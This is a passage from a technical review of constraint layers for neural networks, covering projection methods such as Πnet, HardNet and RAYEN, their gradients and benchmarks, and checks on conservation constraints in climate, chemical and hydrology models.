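| Convex, Πnet | 5.5 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |
| Convex, DC3 | 3.3 ms | 3.3 ms | 7.2 ms | 0.035 s |
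| Convex, JAXopt | 14 ms | 160 ms | 63 ms | 22 s |
| Convex, OSQP | 1.9 ms | 1.9 s | 0.67 s | 11 minutes |
| Convex, OSQP reusing earlier work | 0.6 ms | 0.62 s | 60 ms | 62 s |

Πnet's advantage over the solvers is largest for big batches, which a GPU can process in parallel. For a single small convex problem, OSQP was about nine times as fast as Πnet when OSQP could reuse calculations from earlier problems, and its answer was more accurate. In a separate test with curved constraints called second-order cones, the conventional solver SCS was also faster for single problems. SCS took 0.05 ms on small problems and 11 ms on large ones, while Πnet took 9 ms and 12 ms.

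The solver rows matter to someone who wants to replace an optimiser with a network. No solver can predict soil shares or reactor flows from data, so for networks that do, the useful comparison is between Πnet and JAXopt, which both project a network's output. Πnet was about 10 times as fast as JAXopt on small batches and 70 times as fast on large ones.

Grontas and colleagues were testing their own method, Πnet, so the settings they chose are worth examining. They tuned Πnet automatically but ran DC3 mostly with its default settings, which made training diverge on the large problems until they reduced the correction's step size to 10⁻⁸. They also tried DC3 with a weaker penalty and 50 correction steps instead of 10, and still found Πnet better. Because JAXopt was so slow, they trained it for only 12 passes through the data, compared with 50 for Πnet and 1,000 for DC3. They didn't include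 HardNet, although problems with exactly as many constraints as outputs can just meet its conditions.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Min and Azizan found similar weaknesses in DC3 on nonconvex problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. Its violations rounded to zero, but its average objective value was −12.96, about 9% worse than IPOPT's −14.28. HardNet reached −13.79, about 3% worse than IPOPT, and took 26 ms for the test set, compared with 88 ms for DC3. A network trained with penalties was 15% worse than IPOPT, and its largest equality violation per problem averaged 0.46.

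Constante Flores and colleagues tested DC3 on choosing the output of power stations to meet demand. Its average inequality violation was 0.004 on a grid with 123 variables, but 0.999 on one with 1,126. Both papers promote competing methods, so the researchers may not have tuned DC3 carefully either. Still, three groups have now found that DC3 has trouble with the objective or the constraints, and two of them found large violations on large problems.

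Evidence for Πnet's speed and accuracy still comes mainly from its developers' tests, since neither Zhao and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparisons. The guarantee for equalities follows from returning the point in step 1, so it doesn't depend on those tests.

The power-station experiments also compared decision rules with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The mixture of the safe and task networks had no measurable violations on any of the five grids, and its average cost was at most 1.3% above the optimum. The safe network alone was 9% to 31% above the optimum, so the mixture's low cost came mostly from the task network. On a bond-portfolio problem, the mixture's average gap from the optimum was 2.4%.

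Constante Flores and colleagues' method is significantly faster than the Gurobi solver, as they report, but only on the larger grids. On the largest, with 1,527 variables, the mixture took 2.5 ms and Gurobi 5.5 ms. On the smallest, the mixture took 2.1 ms, while Gurobi found the exact optimum in 0.6 ms.

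## Training through the constraint layer or correcting afterwards

A user can train an ordinary network and add the constraint layer only when making predictions, or keep the layer in place during training so that the loss measures the corrected output. Adding it later works with an existing network and doesn't slow training. Projecting the output afterwards also can't increase the squared error if the target satisfies the constraints. Training with the layer lets the network adapt to it, but takes more computation because the program has to correct every example at every step and pass a gradient back through the correction.

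### The gradient with equality constraints only

Orthogonal projection onto Az = b is a linear map plus a constant:

z′ = Pz + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b, with P = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

A small change dz in the raw output changes the corrected output by P dz. The chain rule therefore multiplies the gradient of the loss L by the transpose of P, and P is symmetric, so

∂L/∂z = P ∂L/∂z′.

This removes the part of the gradient that lies along the rows of A. For the soil shares, P subtracts the average of the gradient's three entries from each entry, which removes the part that would raise or lower all the shares by the same amount. This doesn't hurt training, because shifting all the raw shares equally doesn't change the corrected output.

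In the earlier example, the raw shares are (0.02, 0.90, 0.30) and the true shares are (0.05, 0.80, 0.15). Without the layer, the gradient of half the squared error is (−0.03, 0.10, 0.15). The layer subtracts the average of 0.073 from each component, giving (−0.103, 0.027, 0.077). The ordinary network uses part of each update to correct the sum, while the network with the layer only has to learn how the shares differ.

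The size of the benefit is less clear. Suppose A and b are fixed, the targets satisfy the constraint, and a linear output layer with bias terms fits the targets by least squares for fixed hidden values. Its predictions then satisfy the constraint without any correction, so training with the projection would give the same predictions. Any advantage must come from the hidden layers, from training that stops before the best fit, or from a loss other than least squares.

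The chemical-process results described earlier don't settle whether training through the layer works better than correcting afterwards, because they compare a network trained with projection to one without it. If the ordinary network's errors had been independent and equally large, projecting its outputs afterwards would have cut the root mean squared error by about 11% for the ether plant, 11% for the distillation columns and 25% for the refrigerant column. Training with the projection cut it by 26%, 18% and 12%, respectively. So training through the layer may have helped in the first two cases, but for the refrigerant column a later correction might have done as well.

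### What an active bound does to the gradient

Projecting the same raw output onto non-negative shares that sum to 1 gives (0, 0.8, 0.2). While the bound on sand stays active, silt and clay each fall by half of their joint excess over 1:

z′₂ = z₂ − ½(z₂ + z₃ − 1) = ½(1 + z₂ − z₃) and z′₃ = ½(1 − z₂ + z₃).

The raw value for sand appears in neither formula, so it gets no gradient. The derivatives of the silt and clay outputs with respect to their raw values form the matrix [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]].

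At the corrected output, the gradient of half the squared error is (−0.05, 0, 0.05), and its negative first entry means that sand should increase. Passing the gradient back through the layer gives (0, −0.025, 0.025), so the first entry becomes zero. If training could set the three raw outputs freely, gradient descent would raise silt and lower clay until the corrected output reached (0, 0.825, 0.175). Raw sand would still be 0.02, and it has no effect on the corrected output until it exceeds 0.1. Training without the layer would move raw sand directly towards 0.05.

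In a real network, the weights that produce sand also get gradients from samples whose sand bound is inactive, and these may move the stuck sample off its bound. But each further independent active bound removes another direction from the gradient. If the raw value for silt were 1.6 instead of 0.90, the projection would give (0, 1, 0), and the whole gradient would be zero.

When the training data include targets, a different loss avoids the problem. The Fenchel–Young losses of Blondel and colleagues include

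½‖z − y‖² − ½‖z − z′‖²,

whose gradient with respect to the raw output is simply z′ − y. For this sample that is (−0.05, 0, 0.05), so sand does get a gradient, and three steps of size 1 reach the true shares. This doesn't help a network that minimises a cost directly, without known solutions, or one that has the constraint layer somewhere in the middle.

### Unrolling and implicit differentiation

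For three shares, the derivatives are easy to work out by hand. Layers that compute their output by iteration need a general method.

Unrolling treats the iterations as ordinary network layers. The program stores every intermediate value and applies the chain rule backwards through all the steps. This requires only that each step be differentiable almost everywhere, and it gives the derivative of what the layer computed, even if it stopped early. The main drawback is that memory use grows with the number of steps.

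Stopping early also changes the derivative. If a program unrolled the Πnet rounds shown earlier for the soil sample, the derivative of corrected sand with respect to raw sand would be 0.67 after one round, 0.074 after three and 0.00003 after ten, compared with zero for the exact projection.

Implicit differentiation ignores the route and differentiates the equations that the final answer satisfies. The soil calculation above is a small example, because it treats the active bound as an equation. OptNet applies the same idea to the KKT conditions of a quadratic program. In Πnet, the working point s stops changing at the solution, so s = Φ(s, z), where Φ stands for one round of the algorithm. Differentiating both sides gives

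(I − ∂Φ/∂s) ds = (∂Φ/∂z) dz.

The backward pass solves one linear system of this kind, however many rounds the forward pass took, and it doesn't need to store them.

The method needs a nearly converged forward pass, equations that are differentiable at the solution, and a solvable linear system. Yang and colleagues object that these conditions can easily fail in practice. For quadratic programs, one condition is strict complementarity, which requires every active inequality to have a positive multiplier. The raw shares (0.10, 0.90, 0.30) also project to (0, 0.8, 0.2), but they violate this condition because sand's multiplier is zero. Raising raw sand from 0.10 raises its projected share, while lowering it has no effect, so the derivative doesn't exist there. Layers such as cvxpylayers have a similar requirement. Redundant constraints can also make the linear system singular.

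A raw output chosen at random almost never falls exactly on such a border. Grontas and colleagues solve Πnet's linear system approximately, by default with up to 25 steps of an iterative solver. They compared the result with finite differences on two problems from their small benchmark, using 100 random raw outputs, and the error fell quickly as the number of solver steps increased. They leave a full theory to future work.

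### The HS-Jacobian

Yang and colleagues compute the derivative with a formula that doesn't involve the multipliers. They stack the rows of A and the rows of all the active inequalities into one matrix H and use

J = I − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁺H,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists even if some rows are redundant. If no inequality is active, J is the matrix P from the equality-only case. At (0, 0.8, 0.2), it has zeros for sand and the block above for silt and clay.

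J belongs to a set of matrices called the HS-Jacobian, which Han and Sun introduced in 1997. At most raw outputs of the soil layer, the set contains only one matrix. At the border point (0.10, 0.90, 0.30), it contains two, P and the matrix with zeros for sand, and the formula gives the one with zeros.

The main theoretical result is that the HS-Jacobian is a conservative mapping. This means that if the raw output moves along a continuous path with a well-defined speed at almost every moment, every matrix in the set gives the correct rate of change of the corrected output at almost every moment. A path that only crosses the border is on it just for an instant, which "almost every moment" allows for. On a path that runs along the border, raw sand changes by the average of the changes in silt and clay, and the two matrices give the same rate of change for such a movement. The chain rule also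 holds for conservative mappings, so standard backpropagation can use J as if it were an ordinary derivative.

This removes the need for strict complementarity and for independent active inequalities. The constraints must still be linear and have a solution, and the forward pass must be accurate enough to determine which inequalities are active. Yang and colleagues solved the projection with Gurobi to a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ in two of their three experiments. The formula doesn't restore any lost gradients, since the zero gradients for sand are correct.

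Yang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for Adam. With probability 1, the loss values converge, and every point that the weights keep returning to is a critical point of the loss. The theorem covers the usual activation functions and losses, under these conditions:

- the weights and gradients stay bounded,
- the step sizes shrink faster than 1/log t at step t, but their sum is infinite, and
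- Adam's running average of squared gradients adapts at most four times as fast as its average of gradients.

A critical point need not be a good solution. The stuck composition (0, 0.825, 0.175) is a critical point because its gradient is zero. The step-size condition is also stricter than common practice. Yang and colleagues halved the learning rate every five passes through the data in their own portfolio experiment, and the sum of such steps would stay finite however long training lasted.

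Besides the portfolio and image-matching tasks described earlier, they trained an image classifier whose layers mix eight parallel streams of values. The mixing weights form an 8 × 8 table with non-negative entries, in which every row and column must sum to 1. The design normally uses unrolled Sinkhorn scaling, which they compared with exact projection:

| Method | Peak memory | Accuracy after ten passes |
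|---|---|---|
| Exact projection with J | 64.2 GB | 48.73% |
| Sinkhorn, 20 iterations | 72.2 GB | 48.67% |
| Sinkhorn, 30 iterations | 75.8 GB | 48.56% |

The memory saving is expected because the iterations aren't stored. The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. In all three tasks, the competing method was an unrolled scaling method, which differs in both its output and its derivative. The experiments therefore support exact projection as a practical choice, but they don't compare J with implicit differentiation.

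In the image-matching task, the network could assign a value near zero to a correct match early in training. The loss, binary cross-entropy, takes the logarithm of that value, so its gradient could explode. Yang and colleagues had to limit the values used in the loss to between 0.001 and 0.999.

### Does training with the layer give better results?

Lost gradients are a reason to correct afterwards. The main reason to train with the layer is that projecting the best unconstrained output may not give the best permitted one. In the earlier pump problem, the cost z₁² + 2z₂² is smallest when neither pump moves any water. Projecting (0, 0) onto z₁ + z₂ = 3 gives (1.5, 1.5), which has a cost of 6.75, while the optimum (2, 1) has a cost of 6. The projection treats the pumps equally because it minimizes only the distance from (0, 0), not the cost. With squared error, projection does give the best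 permitted output, because the permitted point closest to the target has the smallest error.

Grontas and colleagues give two more extreme examples. In one, the objective is unbounded without the constraints, so a network trained without them diverges. In the other, the objective has two local minima. The unconstrained optimum for an input x is y = x + 2, but the constraint is y ≤ x. Projecting that optimum onto the constraint gives y = x, while the best permitted answer is y = x − 2.

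They also compared the two approaches directly on the small nonconvex problems of their benchmark. One network trained with the Πnet layer in place, and a second trained with soft penalties for violations and got the layer only at test time. After about eight seconds of training each, the first network's objective was on average 0.22% above the reference solver's value, and the second's was 2.18% above it. Constraint violations were the same because both networks used the layer for their predictions. With 50 seconds of training, the first network's gap fell to 0.07%, but neither more training nor more tuning improved the second network.

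The tenfold difference grew with further training, so a difference in speed is unlikely to explain it. But the penalties may account for part of it, since they make the network trade off the objective against the constraints. The result comes from a single benchmark in which the network minimises an objective function. It doesn't carry over to predicting soil shares or reactor flows from consistent data, where projection already gives the permitted output closest to the network's prediction.

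Correcting afterwards failed more visibly when Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Training with the layer brought the robot close to the goal without a collision, but when they applied the projection only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. This makes sense because a projection can block a command that leads into an obstacle but can't find a route around it. This is only one simulated task, but it illustrates a general problem with correcting decisions one at a time when each affects the next.

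A compromise is to train without the constraint layer at first and switch it on later. The early phase brings most raw outputs close to the permitted set, where fewer bounds should be active, and the later phase lets the network adapt to the correction. ENFORCE does something similar when it skips projections that don't reduce the error.

### Soft-radial projection

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* proposes a layer that never removes a gradient direction completely. Like RAYEN, it moves from an interior point z₀ towards the raw output. Let q(z) be the raw output itself if it is permitted, and otherwise the point where the line meets the boundary. The layer returns

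z₀ + r(‖z − z₀‖²)(q(z) − z₀),

where r is a function that increases with distance and approaches 1 without reaching it. Every output therefore lies strictly inside the set, and two different raw outputs never give the same result. Wherever the layer has a derivative, the matrix of derivatives is invertible.

For the soil shares, the layer works within the plane of shares that sum to 1, so its raw output is the equality-only projection (−0.053, 0.827, 0.227). With equal thirds as z₀ and r(ρ) = 0.1 + 0.9ρ/(ρ + 0.1), one of the forms the paper suggests, the hard version, which stops at the boundary, gives (0, 0.76, 0.24). The soft version gives (0.06, 0.68, 0.26), and sand now gets a gradient.

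But an invertible matrix can still shrink a gradient almost to zero. In this example, moving the raw output further out along the line moves the result at 0.25 times the speed. To bring the result 99% of the way to the boundary, the raw output has to be about 5.4 times as far from z₀ as the boundary is, and there the factor drops to 0.004. The paper acknowledges this weakness and proves that no choice of r can satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition everywhere in general, even for a simple squared loss on a ball. The layer also can't produce an exact zero, so it reaches solutions on the boundary only in the limit.

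The layer is unsuitable for correcting a finished network because it changes outputs that are already right. With the same settings, it would turn the true shares (0.05, 0.80, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.70, 0.19). A network trained with the layer learns to compensate by producing more extreme raw outputs.

The paper tests the layer on two tasks, with five random seeds each. The first divides money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in any one, and measures the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability of returns. The second distributes vehicles over 150 city zones, with at most 10% in each, and measures the share of ride requests served.

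| Layer | Sharpe ratio (standard deviation) | Requests served |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-radial | 0.70 (0.06) | 84% |
| RAYEN | 0.60 (0.06) | 84% |
| HardNet, adapted | 0.46 (0.21) | 84% |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.44 (0.13) | 72% |
| DC3, adapted | 0.25 (0.18) | 84% |

Orthogonal projection did badly on the second task, which fits the argument about lost gradients, since many zones can be at a bound at once. RAYEN matched soft-radial projection, although it loses gradients too. Outside the permitted set, RAYEN loses only the gradient along the line from z₀, however many bounds there are. Losing that one direction seems harmless here, so this task is no reason to prefer soft-radial projection to RAYEN.

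The portfolio result favours soft-radial projection, but better gradients may not be the reason. The layer pulls every portfolio towards z₀, which the paper suggests setting to an equal split among the assets when their limits are equal. This pull alone could reduce trading and risk. The soft-radial portfolios did trade much less, with a turnover of 0.04 compared with 0.11 for RAYEN. Pulling RAYEN's outputs towards the same point by a fixed fraction would help separate the two effects. Speed is a clearer advantage over orthogonal projection, at 0.76 ms per prediction compared with 5.81 ms in the portfolio task, but RAYEN was just as fast.

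### Does the layer limit what a network can represent?

An orthogonal projection layer rules out outputs that violate the constraints without preventing the network from approximating functions that satisfy them. Projection never moves two points further apart, and it leaves permitted points where they are. So if an ordinary network comes within ε of a function that satisfies the constraints, projecting its output keeps it within ε. On a bounded region, large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, so with projection they can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. This property is called universal approximation under constraints.

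HardNet needs a separate argument, because its correction doesn't go to the closest point and can increase the error. In the notation used earlier, its inequalities are G̃p ≤ g̃, where p contains the predicted outputs. If p is within ε of a permitted target, the violations have a length of at most ‖G̃‖ε, and the correction multiplies this by at most ‖G̃⁺‖. The error in p after the correction is therefore at most (1 + ‖G̃‖‖G̃⁺‖)ε. Min and Azizan prove universal approximation for HardNet under three assumptions:

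- the constraints have a solution for every input,
- the layer can solve the equalities for the same outputs at every input, and
- the rows of G̃ are linearly independent.

If two rows are nearly parallel, the last assumption still holds, but ‖G̃⁺‖ can be very large. The ordinary network may then need to be far more accurate than the final result.

Zhao and colleagues prove the same property for CAffNet without limiting the number of constraints or requiring them to be independent. Their theorem assumes a closed and bounded set of inputs, constraint data that vary continuously with the input, and at least one permitted output for each input. In part of the proof, they compare the layer's output with a candidate point without showing that the point is permitted. The conclusion still holds for ordinary Euclidean distance, because setting CAffNet's second network to zero turns the layer into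 an exact orthogonal projection. When the second network is active, the output can jump as the input changes, because a different candidate may become the closest. Such a jump could abruptly change a robot's commands.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will reach them. For example, projection onto the triangle of soil shares can produce the true composition (0.05, 0.80, 0.15) from many raw outputs, including the composition itself. Yet gradient descent on the squared error, starting from the raw output (0.02, 0.90, 0.30), ends with a sand share of zero instead of 0.05.

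## Checking the constraint data and the finished model

A constraint layer enforces whatever A and b the user supplies. If they are wrong, the residual is still zero, so measuring it on the finished model won't reveal the mistake. The most useful checks therefore come before training, when a mismatch between the targets and the constraint can still expose it.

### Do the targets satisfy the constraint?

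The simplest check is to compute the residual, Ay − b, for every training example. For simulated data, it should be close to rounding error. Chen and colleagues discarded simulations whose balance errors exceeded 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶, depending on the process. Large residuals throughout a dataset may indicate a mistake in A, such as the wrong units. The reactor's balance z₁ + z₂ = 10 holds for flows in moles but not in kilograms, because each kilogram of benzene that reacts becomes about 1.36 kilograms of ethylbenzene.

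Measurements rarely satisfy a constraint exactly, but their residuals should average out to about zero. Suppose a laboratory measures the three soil shares with independent errors of about 0.02 each. The sum typically misses 1 by about 0.035, but the average residual over 400 samples should be within a few thousandths of zero. If it is −0.06, random noise can't explain it. The laboratory may have reported shares of the whole sample, including 6% organic matter, in which case sand, silt and clay shouldn't sum to 1. Plotting the residuals against the inputs also helps, since a missing term may matter only in one season or at high feed rates.

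Random noise alone is no reason to drop a constraint. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from a noisy target to any output that satisfies the constraint equals the squared distance from the projected target to that output, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the output. For measured shares that sum to 1.22, this amount is 0.0161. It raises the reported error of a hard-constrained network but doesn't change which weights minimize that error.

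*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) found something similar for soft constraints. It added independent noise to simulated time series, so the totals no longer equalled the sums of their parts. Penalising inconsistent forecasts still reduced the scaled error slightly, from 0.70 to 0.68 with the same kind of model. Sha and colleagues trained on weather data that don't strictly conserve mass and energy either, and their corrected model still forecast better.

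### Is there always a solution?

The layer also needs b at prediction time. In climate downscaling, which turns a coarse map into a finer one, b is the input itself, because the fine cells inside each coarse cell must average to that cell's value. *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022) notes that training pairs satisfy this constraint exactly if the coarse map is an average of the fine one, but only approximately if the two maps come from separate simulations.

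Sometimes a term of the budget is missing. *ClimSim-Online* (2023), a large dataset for training climate networks, doesn't include the rain and snow suspended in the air, which causes errors of a couple of percent in the water balance. Its networks also don't predict the radiation leaving the top of the model, so the energy balance can't be enforced.

The rows of A must be linearly independent. Adding the reactor's redundant ethylene balance, z₁ + z₃ = 8, would make AAᵀ singular. Measurement noise could also make the constraints contradictory. For example, if a separate flow meter gives 8.1 instead of 8, no set of flows satisfies all three equations.

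Finally, outputs within the permitted ranges must be able to satisfy Az = b. Three sigmoid outputs can't sum to 3, because each stays below 1. They can sum to 2.99, but equal outputs would then need pre-activations of about 5.7, where the sigmoid is almost flat and Newton's method is unreliable. Multiple constraints need to be checked together. For example, two sigmoids can sum to 1.8, and they can differ by 0.5, but doing both would require outputs of 1.15 and 0.65. A linear program can check all the constraints at once by finding the solution of Az = b that lies furthest inside the permitted ranges. If b changes with the input, this check should cover the training data and the extreme inputs the network might receive in use.

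### Constraints on scaled outputs

Networks usually train on scaled targets, and a common mistake is to apply the original constraint to them. If y = Sỹ + μ, where ỹ is the scaled output, μ contains the means and S is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations, substituting into Ay = b gives

ASỹ = b − Aμ.

Suppose the soil shares have means of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. The means already sum to 1, so the correct constraint on the scaled outputs is

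0.15ỹ₁ + 0.10ỹ₂ + 0.10ỹ₃ = 0.

A layer that instead makes the scaled outputs sum to 1 can output (1, 0, 0), which converts back to shares of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. These sum to 1.15, but the layer's own residual is zero, so the error appears only in physical units. The scaled output (1, −1, −0.5) satisfies the correct constraint and gives shares of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, which sum to 1.

One way to avoid the mistake is to convert the outputs back to their original units before applying the constraint. *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Flow Matching for Climate Downscaling* (Debeire, Paçal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a penalty. Projecting in original units and projecting in scaled units satisfy the same constraint but give different results, because scaling changes which point is closest. Projecting the scaled outputs is equivalent to the uncertainty-weighted correction with S² as the covariance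 matrix. In this example, it would subtract 53% of any excess from sand instead of a third.

Scaling also affects the range of outputs the model can produce. Suppose a sigmoid predicts each reactor flow as a fraction of its largest training value, 7 for ethylbenzene and 9 for unreacted benzene. The two predicted flows always sum to less than 16, so the constraint has no solution for a benzene feed of 17, even though the real plant could handle it.

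### Reporting the residual

After training, the largest residual matters as much as the average. If 999 predictions satisfy the mass balance exactly and one creates 50 tonnes of material, the average residual is only 0.05 tonnes and the median is zero. Marsh and colleagues report that conditioning reduced the median violation in their battery model by a factor of more than 100 for the voltage constraint and more than 10,000 for the heat constraint, but these medians don't show how large the worst violations are. Averages should use absolute or squared residuals, since positive and negative ones can cancel.

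A report should give residuals both in physical units, so that readers can judge their consequences, and relative to b, so that they can compare cases of different sizes. The relative residual is undefined when b is zero, as in the reactor's second balance when the two feeds are equal. Dividing by the sum of the terms' absolute values, here |z₂| + |z₃|, avoids this.

If a model runs on its own output, a report should also include the accumulated drift, preferably next to that of a conventional model. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) does this for STRATA, a weather network with no conservation constraints. In one 24-hour run, its total water vapour rose by 4.82%, compared with 0.30% in the physical model SCREAM. Evaporation and rain also change water vapour in the real atmosphere, so the comparison is more informative than the 4.82% alone. The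 mass of dry air should stay constant over a day, but STRATA's rose by 0.51%, while SCREAM's change rounded to 0.00%.

### Rounding and later processing

Even a perfect layer can satisfy a constraint only as closely as the computer can store the numbers. Near one million, 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a computer stores a total of 1,000,000.03 kg as exactly 1,000,000 kg. A tolerance of 0.01 kg is smaller than this spacing and therefore too tight for totals of that size. With 64-bit numbers, the spacing is about 10⁻¹⁰.

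Rounding matters more when large terms nearly cancel. If z₂ and z₃ are both about a million and must differ by 2, rounding them to 32 bits can change the difference by up to 0.0625, or 3% of b. A reasonable tolerance therefore depends on the size of the terms as well as on b. Computing the residual in 64-bit arithmetic adds no noticeable rounding error.

Nearly dependent rows amplify these errors. Suppose the rows of A are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.0003). Subtracting the first constraint from the second gives

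z₃ = (b₂ − b₁) / 0.0003,

which multiplies any error in b₂ − b₁ by about 3,300. With both totals near 10, 32-bit rounding alone can change z₃ by 0.003. The projection formula makes matters worse because it uses AAᵀ, whose last entry is 2.00000009. A 32-bit computer rounds this to 2, which makes the matrix singular even though the rows are independent. Using 64-bit arithmetic solves the rounding problem, but an error of 0.001 in measuring b₂ would still change z₃ by 3.3. In that case, it is better to drop or loosen one of the constraints. The ratio of A's largest to smallest singular value, about 9,400 here, gives an early warning.

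Later processing can also make correct outputs violate the constraint. Rounding the shares 0.054, 0.803 and 0.143 to two decimals gives a sum of 0.99, which leaves one tonne of a 100-tonne load unaccounted for. Storing 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, changes them to about 0.0500, 0.8008 and 0.1504, which sum to 1.0012 and add 122 kg to the same load. Averaging the outputs of several networks preserves the constraint, but taking the median of each output may not. For example, the shares (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) each sum to 1, but their medians are all 0.3 and sum to 0.9.

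When a model's output needs several corrections, their order matters. Sha and colleagues first set negative values to zero, then adjust atmospheric water to conserve dry air, rainfall to balance the water budget, and temperature to balance energy. Each adjustment leaves the earlier balances intact. If they corrected rainfall before atmospheric water, the second change would upset the water budget again. They multiply each quantity by a ratio instead of subtracting an amount, so rainfall and water can't become negative again as long as the ratio is positive. The residual check should use the final values, exactly as the next program will read them.

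### Unfamiliar inputs

Orthogonal projection gives an output that satisfies the constraint for any finite raw output, even if the input is unlike the training data or an adversary chose it to confuse the network. The guarantee still depends on b. If a faulty meter reads 12 when the benzene feed is 10, the layer will make the outputs add up to 12. Iterative layers such as Πnet also need to run for enough iterations on each new input.

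For a model trained with a penalty, testing gives only statistical evidence that the constraints hold. If the outputs for 3,000 independent test inputs all meet the tolerance, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% for inputs from the same source. The test is weak evidence for conditions not in that source, such as a hotter climate or an unusual feed.

Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, measured what happens under such a shift. They trained networks on three months of a simulated ocean-covered planet and tested them on the same planet with the sea surface 4 °C warmer. The table gives mean squared values in squared watts per square metre:

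| Method | Residual, original climate | Residual, warmer climate | Error, original climate | Error, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 458 | 300,000 | 156 | 633 |
| Penalty, 1% of the loss weight | 125 | 2,000 | 154 | 471 |
| Penalty, 50% of the loss weight | 5.0 | 470 | 177 | 496 |
| Completion | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 169 | 567 |

The penalties helped, but their residuals grew 16-fold and 94-fold in the warmer climate. With the heavier penalty, the typical imbalance rose from about 2 watts per square metre in the original climate to about 22, so testing only in the original climate would have missed most of the error. Some violations were much larger than average, since the standard deviations in the warmer climate were three to five times the means. Completion kept the residual at rounding error.

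Completion's prediction error still more than tripled, and both penalised networks were more accurate in the warmer climate. The differences between the constrained networks may not be reliable, because the reported spread is across samples, not repeated training runs. But the experiment clearly shows that a zero residual doesn't mean a prediction is accurate.

Penalties can remain effective under a distribution shift. Debeire and colleagues trained a downscaling model on Central Europe, with a penalty for changing the average rainfall or humidity of a coarse cell. The penalty reduced conservation errors by 41% there and by up to 52% in two unseen regions, one covering Iberia and northern Morocco and the other in northern Europe. It also halved the model's overestimate of rainfall outside the training region. Still, about half of the conservation error remained, even though the constraint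 is linear and b is known.

Other experiments confirm that enforcing conservation doesn't guarantee accuracy. *ACE2* (2024), a network that simulates the atmosphere over decades, used hard constraints to close its dry-air and water budgets. This reduced the errors in average rainfall and evaporation but didn't consistently change the error in total atmospheric water, which was already small. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) found that moisture constraints alone weren't enough to reproduce the atmosphere's fast response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide.

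Chen and colleagues also projected the outputs of an ordinary network after training. This satisfied the balances but reduced the root mean squared error by only 2% for the ether plant and 0.1% for the distillation columns, so the network's errors must have mostly satisfied the balances already. Training with the projection reduced the error more, and nearly all of that reduction came from training through the layer.

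Even a mathematical guarantee may apply only to the model. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) uses a variant of HardNet to train a program that estimates a machine's state from its sensors. The layer enforces an inequality that makes errors in the estimate die out, but the inequality uses a learned model of the machine. To extend the result to the real machine, Bae and colleagues have to assume that the learned model is close enough to it.

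### When the constraint is wrong

Suppose the true outputs satisfy Ay = b*, but the layer enforces Az = b. The prediction error then satisfies A(z − y) = b − b*, however well the network trains. If the soil shares sum to 0.94 because of organic matter, forcing them to sum to 1 makes their errors sum to 0.06. Orthogonal projection would add 0.02 to each of the three shares in an otherwise perfect prediction.

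Hydrology offers a real test, because rainfall measurements are unreliable and water can enter or leave a river basin underground. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, compared an ordinary recurrent network with one that conserves mass in about 530 American river basins. They used two rainfall datasets that disagree about long-term totals, so at least one must be wrong. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow, the median scores were:

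| Rainfall data | Ordinary network | Mass-conserving network | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing the balance appears to reduce skill, but explains only a small part of the conventional model's disadvantage. The loss of skill may be small partly because their constraint is flexible. The mass-conserving network can send water to an unobserved sink, which represents evaporation and other losses, so it can correct for too much recorded rain but not for too little.

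Stricter balances can reduce accuracy more. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) allowed a simple river model to gain or lose unobserved water, which raised its skill score in the driest of 40 years from 0.30 to 0.71. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) made the same change across the United States. The change helped in 71% of river basins and raised the median score from 0.72 to 0.76.

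These improvements don't prove that the missing water came from underground. In the second study, they were largest in the mountainous West and the Northwest, and the extra water seems to have made up for the model's lack of snow. An added term can absorb any error in the balance, so its predicted values need checking too. If the uncertainty is mainly measurement noise, the tolerance in Gaussian conditioning may be a better choice.

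Forecasts of regional and national totals have a similar problem. Actual flu cases in all regions add up to the national number, but the published figures may not, because agencies collect and revise them separately. *When Rigidity Hurts* (Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues, 2023) measures this with a consistency error, the sum of squared differences between each total and its weighted parts. The error was zero for three datasets whose totals came from adding up the parts, but 3.37 for American flu data and 2.44 for a Covid-19 survey.

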